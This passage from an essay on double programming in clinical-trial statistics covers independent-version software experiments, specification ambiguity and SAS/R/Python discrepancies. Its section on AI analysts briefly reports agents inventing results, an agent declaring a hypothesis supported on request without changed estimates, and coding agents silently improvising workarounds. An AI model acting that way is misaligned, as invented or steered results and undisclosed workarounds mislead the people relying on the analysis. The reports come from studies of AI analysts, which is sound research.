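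Knight and Leveson suggested that the shared errors arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may remove one-off slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, the better each programmer tests their own work before the comparison, the larger the proportion of remaining errors the comparison will miss.

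### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, was the best-known advocate of N-version programming. He and three former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result, arguing that the experiment was a casual classroom exercise with too little testing and no proper development method, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their later experiment, six teams wrote flight control software from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

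Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA papers did not report the analysis needed to test independence.

Their answer about diversity is the most relevant to double programming. They had kept their specification short so that programmers could choose their own algorithms. Much of the UCLA specification's length came from design details, including exact algorithms and intermediate values to compute. They thought this had left the six programs with practically the same design. A detailed specification prevents some misunderstandings, but it also spreads any mistake in the prescribed method to every program.

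Later experiments support Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence. A group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of their critics, reached the same conclusion with 20 new programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus also reached it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents as the programmers.

Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as having failed whenever most of its versions failed, whether or not their answers matched. A critic objected that the system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, which is right for a plane in flight. The objection is more persuasive for statistical analysis, because a statistician who sees two different wrong answers before publication can still correct them. Knight and Leveson's coincident failures are therefore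 an upper limit on the errors that a comparison would miss, although yes/no outputs leave less room for wrong answers to differ than most statistical tables do.

### Two average programs or one good one?

Programs that fail together more often than chance would predict can still be more reliable in combination than alone. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into every possible voting group of three, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

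In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued from such evidence that several versions are more reliable than one "good" version and cheaper in the long run, especially when failures are expensive. The relevant alternative to a second programmer is spending the same money to improve the first program. In the invented analysis, double programming leaves 16.9 errors out of 50 if the team resolves every discrepancy correctly. To match that, the production programmer working alone would have to cut their error rate from 5% to 1.7%. This could be difficult, because programmers tend to fix the easy-to-find mistakes first and each further improvement costs more.

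There is some direct evidence that comparing versions finds errors that other checks miss. Knight describes a project on software for protecting a nuclear reactor. After finishing all their other checks, the engineers compared versions automatically and found 18 more errors, about 14% of the total.

Hatton's case is weaker if the advantage of having several versions shrinks as each version gets better, which can happen in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose that better training eliminates all mistakes on the 900 easy derivations but makes no difference to the 100 hard ones. The production programmer's expected errors fall from 50 to 41, but the share of those errors that a second programmer would miss rises from 34% to 41%. The second program is still worthwhile, but it adds less than before.

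Keeping teams apart also limits conversations that could prevent mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues note that Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Double programming involves the same compromise, since a conversation that clarifies a rule can also spread a misunderstanding.

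### Estimating missed errors from the discrepancies

Zheng tries to use the number of discrepancies a team found to estimate how many errors it missed. The model, published in the American Statistical Association's 2019 conference proceedings, treats a program as a long series of small steps. In the model, each programmer's errors fall on these steps at random and independently of the other's. If only one programmer makes an error on a step, the comparison detects it. If both do, the model counts the error as undetectable, which amounts to assuming that their wrong answers match.

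When errors are rare and both programmers are equally accurate, D discrepancies in m steps imply that each programmer made errors on about D/2m of the steps. Both therefore made errors on about m × (D/2m)² = D²/4m of the same steps, which is the estimated number of undetected errors. For example, 60 discrepancies in 6,000 steps imply about 0.15 undetected errors. More discrepancies imply more undetected errors, so Zheng treats a long list of discrepancies as a warning that the check may have missed others.

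The estimate depends on the number of steps in the program, which nobody knows. Dividing the same program into 600 steps instead of 6,000 raises the estimate about tenfold, even though the list of discrepancies is the same.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Zheng concludes that most undetectable errors come from algorithms and data-handling conventions, which several people might find difficult. In the invented analysis, uneven difficulty produces 66 discrepancies in 1,000 derivations. If each derivation counts as one step, Zheng's formula estimates about 1.2 undetected errors, but the true expected number is 16.9. With independent errors there would have been 95 discrepancies, and the formula would have correctly given about 2.5. Shared mistakes lower the estimate while raising the number of errors missed, so a short list of discrepancies may mean either that both programmers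 were careful or that they made the same mistakes.

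## What happens when both programs follow the same specification?

Comparing two programs tests only the decisions that the programmers made separately. If a decision is already in the specification, both programs follow it, and if it is wrong, both give the same wrong number. This is why Finnemeyer and Phares criticised double programming for relying on shared documents. If the specification is vague, however, the programmers fill the gaps in their own ways, and their results differ even when neither has made a mistake.

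### Wrong rules and ambiguous rules

A specification can be clear but wrong. Cancer trials often measure how long patients live without their tumour growing. If a patient's tumour has not grown by the time of the analysis, the statistician censors the patient, which means counting them as free of growth up to a certain date and assuming nothing about what happened afterwards. Suppose the protocol sets this date at the patient's last scan, but the specification uses the "date of last contact". If a patient's last scan, on day 120, shows no growth and the patient answers a phone call on day 200, both programs record 200 days without growth, although the scans support only 120. The programs agree on every patient, so comparing them does not reveal the error. More careful programming would not help, because both programs already follow the specification correctly.

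An ambiguous rule can also lead both programmers to the same wrong reading. Suppose the safety analysis should include "all patients who received a dose", and a nurse stops one patient's infusion after two minutes because of an allergic reaction. The trial's designers meant to include anyone who received any of the drug, but both programmers take "a dose" to mean a complete one, perhaps because the data contain a convenient field for completed infusions. Both programs leave the patient out, so the allergic reaction is missing from the safety tables. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same risk in software written by AI agents. If the code, the tests and the expected outputs all come from one reading of the specification, they can all agree and still be wrong.

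As with the baseline rule, the comparison is useful when the programmers read an ambiguous rule differently. Suppose the blood pressure trial's specification requires a reading taken "four weeks after the week-8 visit, plus or minus three days". A patient's week-8 visit was due on day 56 but happened on day 61. One programmer counts from the planned date and accepts readings from days 81 to 87. The other counts from the actual date and accepts readings from days 86 to 92. The patient's readings were 138 on day 84 and 144 on day 90, so the first program gives a change of −12 and the second gives −6. Real trial schedules involve similar choices. HL7's *Clinical Study Schedule of Activities*, part of a standard for exchanging health data, describes two main ways to calculate a visit window, from the target timepoint or from the reference timepoint.

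Whether an ambiguity shows up depends on the data. If every patient comes in on schedule, the two programs' windows cover the same days and their results match. The programs may therefore agree in an early dry run and disagree months later, after the first late visit.

### How much should the specification settle?

A team can prevent most of these disagreements by writing more rules down, but Case and Huang warn against specifying everything. If the documents were complete, they argue, the second programmer would always get the same results as the first, so the documents need to leave some "room for interpretation".

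An invented example shows when it helps for a specification to leave decisions open. Suppose an analysis involves 100 decisions, each with two plausible answers, only one of which the protocol's authors intended. Either the specification settles a decision or each programmer has to. The table leaves out ordinary coding errors, which the comparison can catch either way.

| Who makes the decision | Both programs right | Programs differ | Matching errors |
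|---|---|---|---|
| The specification's author, wrong 2% of the time | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Each programmer independently, wrong 10% of the time | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| Each programmer independently, wrong 20% of the time | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Two programmers who always choose alike, wrong 10% of the time | 90 | 0 | 10 |

Leaving a decision open reduces undetected errors only if the two programmers would both get it wrong less often than the specification's author would alone. The author usually knows the trial better than the programmers do, so it makes sense to write most decisions down. Even when leaving a decision open helps, it creates a lot of work. If each programmer is wrong 10% of the time, the team avoids one matching error but has to investigate 18 disagreements, and the production program was right in half of those.

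Leaving room for interpretation in the specification doesn't help if both programmers interpret it the same way, as two copies of one AI model may well do. In Gao and Xiao's stock-market experiment, the two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, each consistently favored particular measures. Much of the disagreement among the 150 agents was therefore between the two models, and less was between agents running the same model.

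One task in the experiment was to estimate the yearly change in trading volume. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variance in their estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents who had made the same choice it spanned 0.25 points at most. Adding "in dollars" to the instructions would have removed nearly all the disagreement. But if the research question required shares, the added words would also have made every agent wrong in the same way, and comparing their estimates would not have revealed the error.

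### Nine teams rebuild one group of patients

Ordinary prose leaves a lot open to interpretation, even when experts write it for other experts. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) asked nine teams to reconstruct a study's patient group from its published description. The patients had type 2 diabetes and chronic lung disease and had started taking a GLP-1 drug. The organisers chose the study partly because it described its methods so fully, with a flow chart of patient selection and a diagram of the time windows.

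The 54 participants worked for a day in teams that each had at least one data specialist and one epidemiologist or clinical expert. All teams used the same software and the same ready-made lists of diagnosis and drug codes, so they could differ only in the logic they applied.

With help from the study's original author, the organisers had built a reference version with ten criteria, which selected 6,196 patients. The teams' versions selected between 2,159 and 63,619. Together they departed from the reference version 52 times, and every team did so on at least four criteria. Patients selected by both a team's version and the reference version made up between 0% and 35.4% of all patients selected by either.

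All nine teams correctly implemented the minimum age and the required year of earlier records. They had more trouble with a criterion requiring "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters" involving both diseases in the year before the drug, based on diagnoses or prescriptions. Ostropolets and colleagues print four of the teams' interpretations. In some, a prescription had to come from one of these visits, while in another, a prescription alone was enough. One interpretation required both diseases to appear at the same visit.

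Three of the four readings also ended the search on the day before the patient started the drug, while the reference version included the start day. The "last value before treatment" rule has the same ambiguity. If a production programmer and a validating programmer had used two of those three readings, comparing their results could have exposed where the readings differed, but not that both left out the start day.

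The reference version was an imperfect standard. The original study had 4,150 patients on the drug, about a third fewer than the reference version selected. A later reproduction, *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, came much closer to the original, with 4,315. Ostropolets and colleagues suggest that different database releases may partly explain the mismatch between their reference group and the published one. They also acknowledge that the eight-hour limit may have affected the teams' work.

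They propose requiring researchers to share their code, because a written description cannot convey complex logic reliably. This would help anyone who wants to reproduce a study, but it would defeat the purpose of double programming. A trial specification is also normally much more detailed than a journal article, so two programmers in a trial should disagree far less often than these teams did.

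Vague instructions affect exact numbers more than conclusions. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce the results of a study on immigration and policy preferences, some with the original code and others with only a description of the methods and results. The teams with code matched the direction and statistical significance of 95.7% of the results, and the other teams matched 89.3%. When the numbers had to agree to two decimal places, the rates fell to 76.9% and 48.1%. Double programming compares exact numbers, so a description good enough to preserve a study's conclusions could still leave about half of its numbers mismatched and in need of investigation.

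### AI analysts with room to choose

AI agents make it easy to repeat an analysis thousands of times under loose instructions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. The agent decided how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical model to use.

The three datasets covered red cards and skin tone in football, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys with questions about television news. The experiment used four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and five personas. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The other two were told to search for supporting evidence, one of them by any means. A separate AI auditor read the full record of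 each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity.

The 3,303 analyses that passed still reached opposite conclusions from the same data. On the election surveys, they disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Agents with the most extreme evidence-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than the doubtful ones, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Results also depended on the model, especially for the football and programming data. All four models date from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

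When AI programmers do double programming, the prompt is part of the specification. If both receive a prompt that hints at the result the company hopes for, their analyses may be biased in the same direction.

Bertran and colleagues also tried a much tighter specification. They gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analysed the football data and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion. This is what a good specification should achieve. But if the method had been faulty, the agents might have clustered around it just as closely, unless some of them had rejected it.

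Agents can also use different methods and still largely agree on the answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. More than 70 human teams had already analysed the same data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports that those teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

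Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run and Codex averaged 18. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, whereas Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs. Even so, most estimates from both agents were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were most of the human teams' estimates.

When the prompt told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning a set of estimates into a conclusion. A specification should therefore include that rule, and the comparison should cover the conclusions as well as the estimates.

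Alizadeh and colleagues also found that an anti-immigration persona changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, however, agents with different personas analysed immigration data that 42 human teams had already analysed, and reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing ideologies. The effect probably depends on the model and on how the prompt describes the persona, so it would be unwise to assume that personas are harmless.

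In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published article. From the methods alone, the agents got the direction and significance right about 70% to 80% of the time but almost never matched the exact figures. With the original code, they matched them all, apart from one misprint in the article. Much of the difference came from four small, undocumented choices, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the income data. These choices could change the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

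### Which gaps matter?

No one writing a specification can settle every choice in advance. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) used AI to catalogue the decisions in 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 human ones. They found 317 decision points, with 777 options in total. Bertran and colleagues had already made a list of decisions for the same data, but it lacked 60% of the most frequently encountered decision points in the new catalogue.

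Most of the 317 decisions were rare. Only 17 both came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts. The method for calculating standard errors was most strongly associated with whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported. The agents chose their own methods, so this does not prove that the choice caused the difference, but it suggests that an extra sentence in the specification would be most useful there. The catalogue also involves some judgement. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the final grouping on identical input, the total ranged from about 281 to 317, with most of the variation among the rare decisions.

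Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. This figure is uncertain, since it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading. Still, two programmers who compare only their written accounts could easily miss a difference in what their programs do.

### Listing the ambiguities before coding

As a precaution that takes little effort, the validating programmer can list every ambiguity in the specification before writing any code. Once they have written a program, they have chosen one reading and may no longer notice that another was possible.

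AI models are moderately good at a similar task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used them to look for faults in a set of data-analysis tasks, some of which human experts had already corrected. In one task, the instructions specified a correlation between two properties of genes, but the reference program first applied a filter missing from the instructions. In another, the program adjusted for patients' sex, a step also missing from the instructions. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 problems the experts had found, and five models together identified 20.

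These models could compare the specification with the reference program. A validating programmer has only the specification and would probably find fewer problems, since nothing in it indicates a hidden filter. Merck's test of AI-written validating programs also found ambiguities, so the approach can work in trials. The results for five models suggest collecting lists of problems from several readers, including the production programmer, before anyone starts coding.

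A list of choices can also expose a rule that is clear but wrong. In Gao and Xiao's system for examining published studies, one AI agent lists the possible choices, and another judges whether each is valid before anyone has calculated a result. In three of the ten studies, the second agent judged the study's own main choice invalid. One of these studies had selected its sample using a variable that the treatment could have affected. A validating programmer who followed that study's specification would have selected the same sample. The agent's judgements could be mistaken, but they give a human expert something specific to examine.

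### Answering questions in writing

The specification's author can resolve the ambiguities on the list by answering each question in writing and sending the answer to both programmers. Both then have the same information, and later readers have a record that explains the rule. The answer should be based on the protocol and the purpose of the analysis. If the author just repeats what the production program does, the validating programmer ends up copying the production result without seeing it.

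Each answer tightens the specification, with the usual cost. If the author is wrong, both programs will be wrong.

When a programmer asks the specification's author about an unclear rule, both programmers could write down how they would have read it before they see the answer. If their readings match each other but differ from the author's, the team has found an error that comparing the two programs would have missed. If this happens often, the two programmers probably share other misreadings, including some that neither has thought to ask about.

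### Writing two specifications

The most thorough remedy is for two people to write separate specifications from the protocol, one for each programmer. In the cancer trial, one person might write "date of last contact" by mistake, but the other would probably write "last scan", and the programs would give different results. A list of ambiguities or written answers would probably miss this mistake, because the wrong rule is clear and nobody would have a reason to ask about it.

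No one seems to have published a test of separate specifications in clinical trials. Vertex's outside programmers come close, since they work from the protocol, the analysis plan and the raw data. But Case and Huang note that some details may exist only in the specifications for the analysis datasets. An outside programmer who has to look them up there is again sharing part of the specification.

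In the nine-team study, each team in effect wrote its own specification from the same description, and investigating 60,000 mismatched patients one at a time would be laborious. Comparing the two programmers' specifications before coding begins would be more efficient. A reviewer who puts the censoring rules side by side can see that one refers to a scan and the other to a phone call, without working backwards from two different survival estimates. The reviewer will miss differences that look like mere wording, so each programmer should still work from their own version, and the team should compare the results.

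Writing a separate specification for each program doubles the specification work as well as the programming, so it is easiest to justify for the primary outcome and the rules that decide which patients enter the main analyses. Both specifications are still based on the same protocol, so if the protocol gives the wrong censoring date, two faithful specifications will repeat the error.

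## Why can two correct programs give different numbers?

Two programmers can read a specification the same way, make no mistakes and still get different results, because statistical packages have choices built into them. A specification that requires "the lower quartile" rarely includes the formula, so each programmer gets their package's default. Packages also use different algorithms and round intermediate results differently, and some contain bugs.

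In the past, double programming seldom led to two correct programs giving different numbers. Jen, Varney and colleagues (2023) write in *Key Considerations When Understanding Differences in Statistical Methodology Implementations Across Programming Languages* that until recently both programmers nearly always worked in the same language. In clinical trials this was usually SAS. If both programs call the same SAS procedure, they share its defaults and its bugs. When companies also began to use the free languages R and Python, programmers found numbers that did not match even though each package followed its own documentation. PHUSE and several statistical societies now run CAMIS (Comparing Analysis Method Implementations in Software), a project that records these differences in a public repository so that each company doesn't have to investigate them from scratch.

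### Rounding and quartiles

Rounding 2.5 to a whole number gives 3 in SAS and 2 in R and Python. The ordinary ROUND function in SAS rounds halves away from zero, while the other two languages round them to the nearest even number. SAS's *Round to even* (2019) explains that the even rule avoids bias in totals. For example, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 add up to 8. Rounding each to the nearest even number first also gives a total of 8, but rounding the halves up gives 10.

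Neither rule is wrong. Jen and colleagues believe that nobody had asked how clinical trial reports should round until this difference came to light. Programmers can follow the same rule in both languages, since SAS has a second function that rounds halves to even and add-on packages for R can round halves away from zero. Even then, CAMIS's *R v SAS rounding* warns that the SAS function and one of its R equivalents give incorrect answers in rare cases, which differ between the two.

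Rounded results can also differ because computers store most decimals inexactly. The stored value of 0.15 is slightly less than 0.15, so it is not exactly halfway between 0.1 and 0.2. According to the R documentation, as quoted by R-bloggers (2023), rounding 0.15 to one decimal place could give either 0.1 or 0.2.

The lower quartile of 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16 is 2 in SAS and 2.5 in R. SAS offers five definitions of a percentile and uses the fifth by default, according to CAMIS's *Calculating Quantiles (percentiles) in SAS*. Under the formula in SAS's *The STDIZE Procedure*, the number of values is multiplied by 0.25, which gives 1.5. Because this is not a whole number, SAS rounds it up to 2 and takes the second value. R instead multiplies the number of gaps between the values, five, by 0.25. This gives 1.25, so the quartile lies 1.25 gaps past the first value, or a quarter of the way from the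 second value to the third. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, uses the same method by default and calls it "linear", according to its current documentation.

The upper quartile is 11 by the SAS method and 10 by the R method. The interquartile range, a common measure of spread, is therefore 9 in SAS and 7.5 in R. With hundreds of patients, the values lie closer together and the difference is usually very small.

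### Different quantities with the same name

"Standard deviation" has two common definitions. The numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 have a mean of 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 32. Dividing by 8, the number of values, and taking the square root gives 2. Dividing by 7 instead gives about 2.14. The first figure describes the spread of these eight numbers, while the second estimates the spread in the population they came from. The gap is 7% for eight patients but 0.1% for 500, so two programs that use different definitions might print the same value for the whole trial and different values for a small subgroup.

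Two people using the same SAS procedure could get different results by choosing different reference categories, as an example in *SAS comparisons* (Therneau, 2026) shows. Therneau maintains survival, the standard R package for analysing the time until an event such as death. PHREG, the corresponding SAS procedure, can print a "joint test" of whether each variable affects the outcome. In a small invented dataset with two categorical variables, the test statistic for the first variable was 7.9, 5.4, 0.7 or 2.4, depending on which category of the second served as the reference. A statistic of 7.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, and 0.7 to about 0.70.

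This happens because the model lets the effect of the first variable depend on the second. The test then compares the first variable's groups only within the reference category, although users tend to think of it as an overall test. A fifth way of coding the categories gives 5.3, which matches the overall test. Two SAS programmers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about statistical significance because they ordered the categories differently.

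### Tied deaths in Cox regression

Cox regression estimates how a treatment or risk factor changes the rate of an event such as death. For each death, the program calculates the probability that it would happen to that patient and not to someone else. This is the patient's risk divided by the total risk of everyone still in the study. The program then searches for the effect size that makes the observed sequence of deaths most probable.

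The theory assumes that no two patients die at exactly the same time, but trials usually record only the day. Suppose two patients with risks a and b die on the same day, when the total risk of everyone still in the study is S. The first death has S as its denominator. For the second, one ought to subtract the risk of whoever died first, but the data do not show who that was. The Breslow method subtracts nothing, and the Efron method subtracts half of each patient's risk. The denominators for the two deaths together are:

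Breslow: S × S

Efron: S × (S − (a + b)/2)

Therneau (2022), in *Software validation*, compares the deaths to a lottery. The Breslow method keeps the first patient drawn in the pool for the second draw, so the same patient could die twice.

Therneau works through the methods by hand for six patients. Of the three with a risk factor, one dies on day 1, one leaves the study that day, and one dies on day 6. Of the three without it, one also dies on day 6, one leaves on day 8, and one dies on day 9. The hazard ratio, r, is the death rate with the risk factor divided by the rate without it. Four patients remain at the start of day 6, with a total risk of r + 3.

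| Method | Denominator for the two deaths on day 6 | Estimated hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Breslow | (r + 3) × (r + 3) | 4.37 |
| Efron | (r + 3) × (r + 5)/2 | 5.35 |
| Exact partial likelihood | 3r + 3 | Infinite |

The exact method considers every pair of patients who could have died on day 6. For these data, the probability of the observed deaths keeps rising as r increases, so no finite value of r maximizes it.

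Two correct Cox regression programs can give different numbers because they handle tied failure times differently by default. SAS and Stata use Breslow's method, according to *The PHREG Procedure* (SAS/STAT 15.2) and Stata's *Tied failure times*. R's survival package and the machine-learning platform H2O use Efron's, according to the package manual (version 3.8-9) and H2O's help page *ties*. The R manual explains that Breslow's method is the easiest to program, so most packages had it first and kept it as the default for compatibility. SAS's own documentation describes Efron's results as generally much closer to the exact ones.

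In larger datasets the choice rarely matters. Therneau compared the methods on a colon cancer trial with 468 recurrences. With times in days, both methods gave a hazard ratio of 0.599 for one treatment. Rounding the times down to whole months created many more ties, with over 20 recurrences in some months, but the Breslow estimate rose only to 0.602. These differences are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, but an exact comparison of two outputs would still flag them.

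Two programmers could both follow a specification that says "use the exact method" and get different hazard ratios, because "exact" means different things in R and SAS. CAMIS's *R vs SAS* explains that R's "exact" option corresponds to SAS's "discrete" option. SAS's "exact" option is a different calculation, which the R package doesn't offer.

### Confidence intervals for survival

Jen and colleagues ran the same survival analysis in R and SAS on 500 patients hospitalized with a heart attack. The hazard ratio was 0.583 in R and 0.584 in SAS because the programs used different methods for tied event times. The confidence intervals for median survival time differed more. In the smaller of the two groups, which had 78 patients, the median was 2.37 years in both programs, but the interval was 1.27 to 4.24 years in R and 1.15 to 3.77 years in SAS.

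R and SAS both calculate the confidence interval for a survival probability on a transformed scale and then convert it back. By default, R takes the logarithm of the probability, while SAS takes a logarithm twice. The SAS method keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. The upper limit from the R method can exceed 100%, and R then cuts it off at 100%, but CAMIS cites simulations in which the R intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to the intended 95%. Each package also offers the other's method, and CAMIS got identical results once both used the same settings.

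Matching the settings does not remove every difference. In another CAMIS example, five of ten patients have died by day 87 and the other five are alive when their follow-up ends, the last on day 118. Estimated survival is exactly 50% from day 87. R reports a median survival of 102.5 days, halfway between 87 and 118. SAS looks for the first time at which survival is below 50%, finds none, and reports that the median is not evaluable. A reader would probably see these as very different results, although both programs estimate the same survival curve.

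### Small numerical differences and thresholds

Many statistical models have no formula that gives the estimate directly, so the program starts with a guess and improves it until further changes are negligible. For Therneau's six patients, the Breslow calculation begins with a log hazard ratio of 0 and moves to 1.6, 1.4727, 1.475284 and 1.475285. SAS and R use different rules for when to stop, so they may print different final digits.

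Stopping rules matter much more when the best estimate is infinite. With the exact method, the program's successive guesses at the log hazard ratio for the same patients are 2.0, 3.1, 4.2, 5.2 and so on, increasing by about one each time. The printed answer then depends almost entirely on when the program stops, and each extra step multiplies the hazard ratio by about 2.7.

The order of the arithmetic can also change a result. Computers use floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, and round after every operation. Therneau points out that (1.1 + 1.3) − 1.4 and 1.1 + (1.3 − 1.4) are therefore not equal on a computer. The difference is too small to matter by itself, but it can have a large effect if it changes the result of a comparison in the program.

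Suppose a trial counts a patient as a responder if blood pressure falls by at least 10%. One patient's pressure goes from 150 to 135, a fall of exactly 10%. Two programs calculate the fall using different formulas, both correct. The first calculates (150 − 135)/150, gets 0.1 and records a response. The second calculates 1 − 135/150 and, because of rounding, gets 0.09999999999999998. This is less than 0.1, so it records no response.

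Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) named this difficulty in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* and showed that no one can guarantee that separately written programs will make the same decisions when they compare the results of finite-precision calculations. Correct programs may produce completely different outputs even though the problem appears to have only one right answer. Calculating with more digits makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them. Rounding the percentage before testing it would make the programs agree on this patient, but two slightly different values could still round to different numbers.

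Accepting small differences between the final outputs doesn't help either, because the outputs here are "yes" and "no". If the readings are whole numbers, the specification can avoid decimals by defining a response as a fall that, multiplied by ten, is at least as large as the starting value. Here 10 × 15 = 150, so both programs record a response. Most model estimates can't avoid decimals this way.

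Cox regression has a less obvious threshold, because the program has to test whether two times are equal. *Roundoff error and Tied Times* (Therneau, 2016) gives a constructed example of 40 patients, with ten patients at each of four follow-up lengths in days. Converting the dates to ages in years and subtracting produced eight different lengths, so some ties were lost, which can change the Cox estimate. Since version 2.40, the survival package has treated almost equal times as tied. SAS software had the same problem, and the company told Therneau in 2016 that it planned to address it.

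### Six packages for one method

Cunningham (2026), in *Six Packages, One Estimator*, used Claude Code to write the same analysis for six packages in R, Stata and Python. All six implement Callaway and Sant'Anna's method for estimating the effect of a policy that different places adopt in different years. The analysis estimated how the opening of mental health centres across Brazil between 2002 and 2016 affected local homicide rates. Cunningham ran 16 versions of it in each package, with up to 29 control variables.

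With no control variables, all six estimates were between 0.3105 and 0.3122. Adding a single variable for population spread five of them from 0.45 to 1.15. Over the whole exercise, estimates ranged from zero to 2.38.

The population variable had values of around ten billion, while another control, the rural share, was about 0.4. Floating-point arithmetic cannot reliably handle numbers of such different sizes in this calculation. The R package `did` checks for this problem and stops the calculation if it finds it. In nine of the 16 versions, it then reported an effect of exactly zero, without a warning. One Python package, `diff-diff`, silently ran the analysis without the controls or computed wrong coefficients.

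Rescaling the control variables removed the false zeros. With four controls, the did package's estimate went from zero to 0.72. But the packages still disagreed, in some versions by a factor of two. Cunningham attributes this to a few remaining extreme municipalities, for which the controls predicted almost perfectly whether a centre would open. The best coefficients can then become infinite, as they did for the six patients, and packages handle this differently. Gelman (2026), in *He fit the same statistical models with three different software and got much different estimates*, finds that unsurprising.

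The packages in Cunningham's comparison differ in method, although Cunningham presents the package as the only thing that varied. The R and Stata packages have different default estimators, both called "doubly robust", and another R package uses machine learning for the same step. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but they cannot explain all of it, because the packages agreed to within 0.08 in the three versions that had other controls but not the population variable.

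Packages can also give the same estimate but different measures of its uncertainty. *How csdid compares with other DiD Stata commands* explains that some difference-in-differences packages treat the set of places adopting the policy each year as fixed, while others treat it as random. That alone makes their standard errors differ, and comparing only the estimates would not reveal the difference.

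When a model fails to fit, an AI agent may improvise a workaround. A commenter on Gelman's post reports that coding agents in this situation start devising "their own idiosyncratic solutions". If the agent does not mention the workaround, a different result from a second implementation may be the first sign of the problem.

### Bugs

Therneau has found that some packages fit a model by the Efron method but calculate its residuals with a formula for the Breslow method. Residuals measure how far each patient's outcome is from the model's prediction, and some standard errors depend on them. Therneau says SAS's PHREG procedure is not quite correct here, although the practical effect was small in every example he examined in detail. His own package passes all the tests he worked out by hand, while SAS passes only some. He wrote both the package and the tests, but he published the arithmetic, so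 anyone can check it.

The R manual describes another fault. Some coding guides recommend putting a package's name in front of every function. In versions of the survival package before 3.8-1, doing this to the function that divides patients into strata, such as hospitals, caused R to fit a different model. The program still ran and printed plausible numbers. A programmer using SAS would not have made the same mistake, so comparing the two programs' results would have exposed it.

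Besides rewriting the analysis in another language, one can look for bugs in a package by running it on data for which the answer is known, such as Therneau's six patients. *Comparing programming languages for data analytics* (2024) tested R and Python libraries against reference datasets from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It recommends R's built-in statistics package for linear regression but Python's scikit-learn for analysis of variance. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, whereas a second implementation tests the package on the trial's own data, including any unusual features.

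### Is a second language worth the trouble?

The main benefit of writing the second program in a different language is that it exposes software faults and unexamined defaults that two programs in the same language would share. It also prepares a company for a regulator's questions. Jen and colleagues point out that a regulator's reviewer may try to reproduce a result in a different language, and the company will have to explain any difference.

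Different rounding rules can cause many false alarms when two programs' results are compared. Suppose a table reports average blood pressures to one decimal place for groups of 20 patients, and each reading is a whole number. Every average is then a multiple of 0.05, so about half of them have a 5 in the second decimal place that must be rounded off. SAS rounds all of these away from zero, while R rounds about half of them toward zero. Roughly a quarter of the averages in the table would differ, even though neither program contains an error.

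Most of these false alarms are avoidable. The specification can state the rounding rule, the percentile definition, the method for ties and the type of confidence interval, and both programmers can set these options explicitly. The CAMIS repository helps whoever writes the specification find which options differ. Once the settings match, any remaining differences are more likely to come from bugs or from small numerical discrepancies, for which the team needs a tolerance.

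A second language seems most worthwhile for complicated models, particularly those that require an iterative search or may fail on unusual data. It adds little for a table that counts patients with headaches, because a bug in the package is unlikely there. Packages in different languages may also share code. R and NumPy, for example, both rely on the LAPACK library for much of their matrix arithmetic.

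Programmers who know that R and SAS often disagree may be too quick to blame the software. Therneau quotes a user who wrote, "I found a bug in your software; it gives a different answer than SAS." The user had given the two programs slightly different datasets.

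## How are disagreements resolved without copying the first answer?

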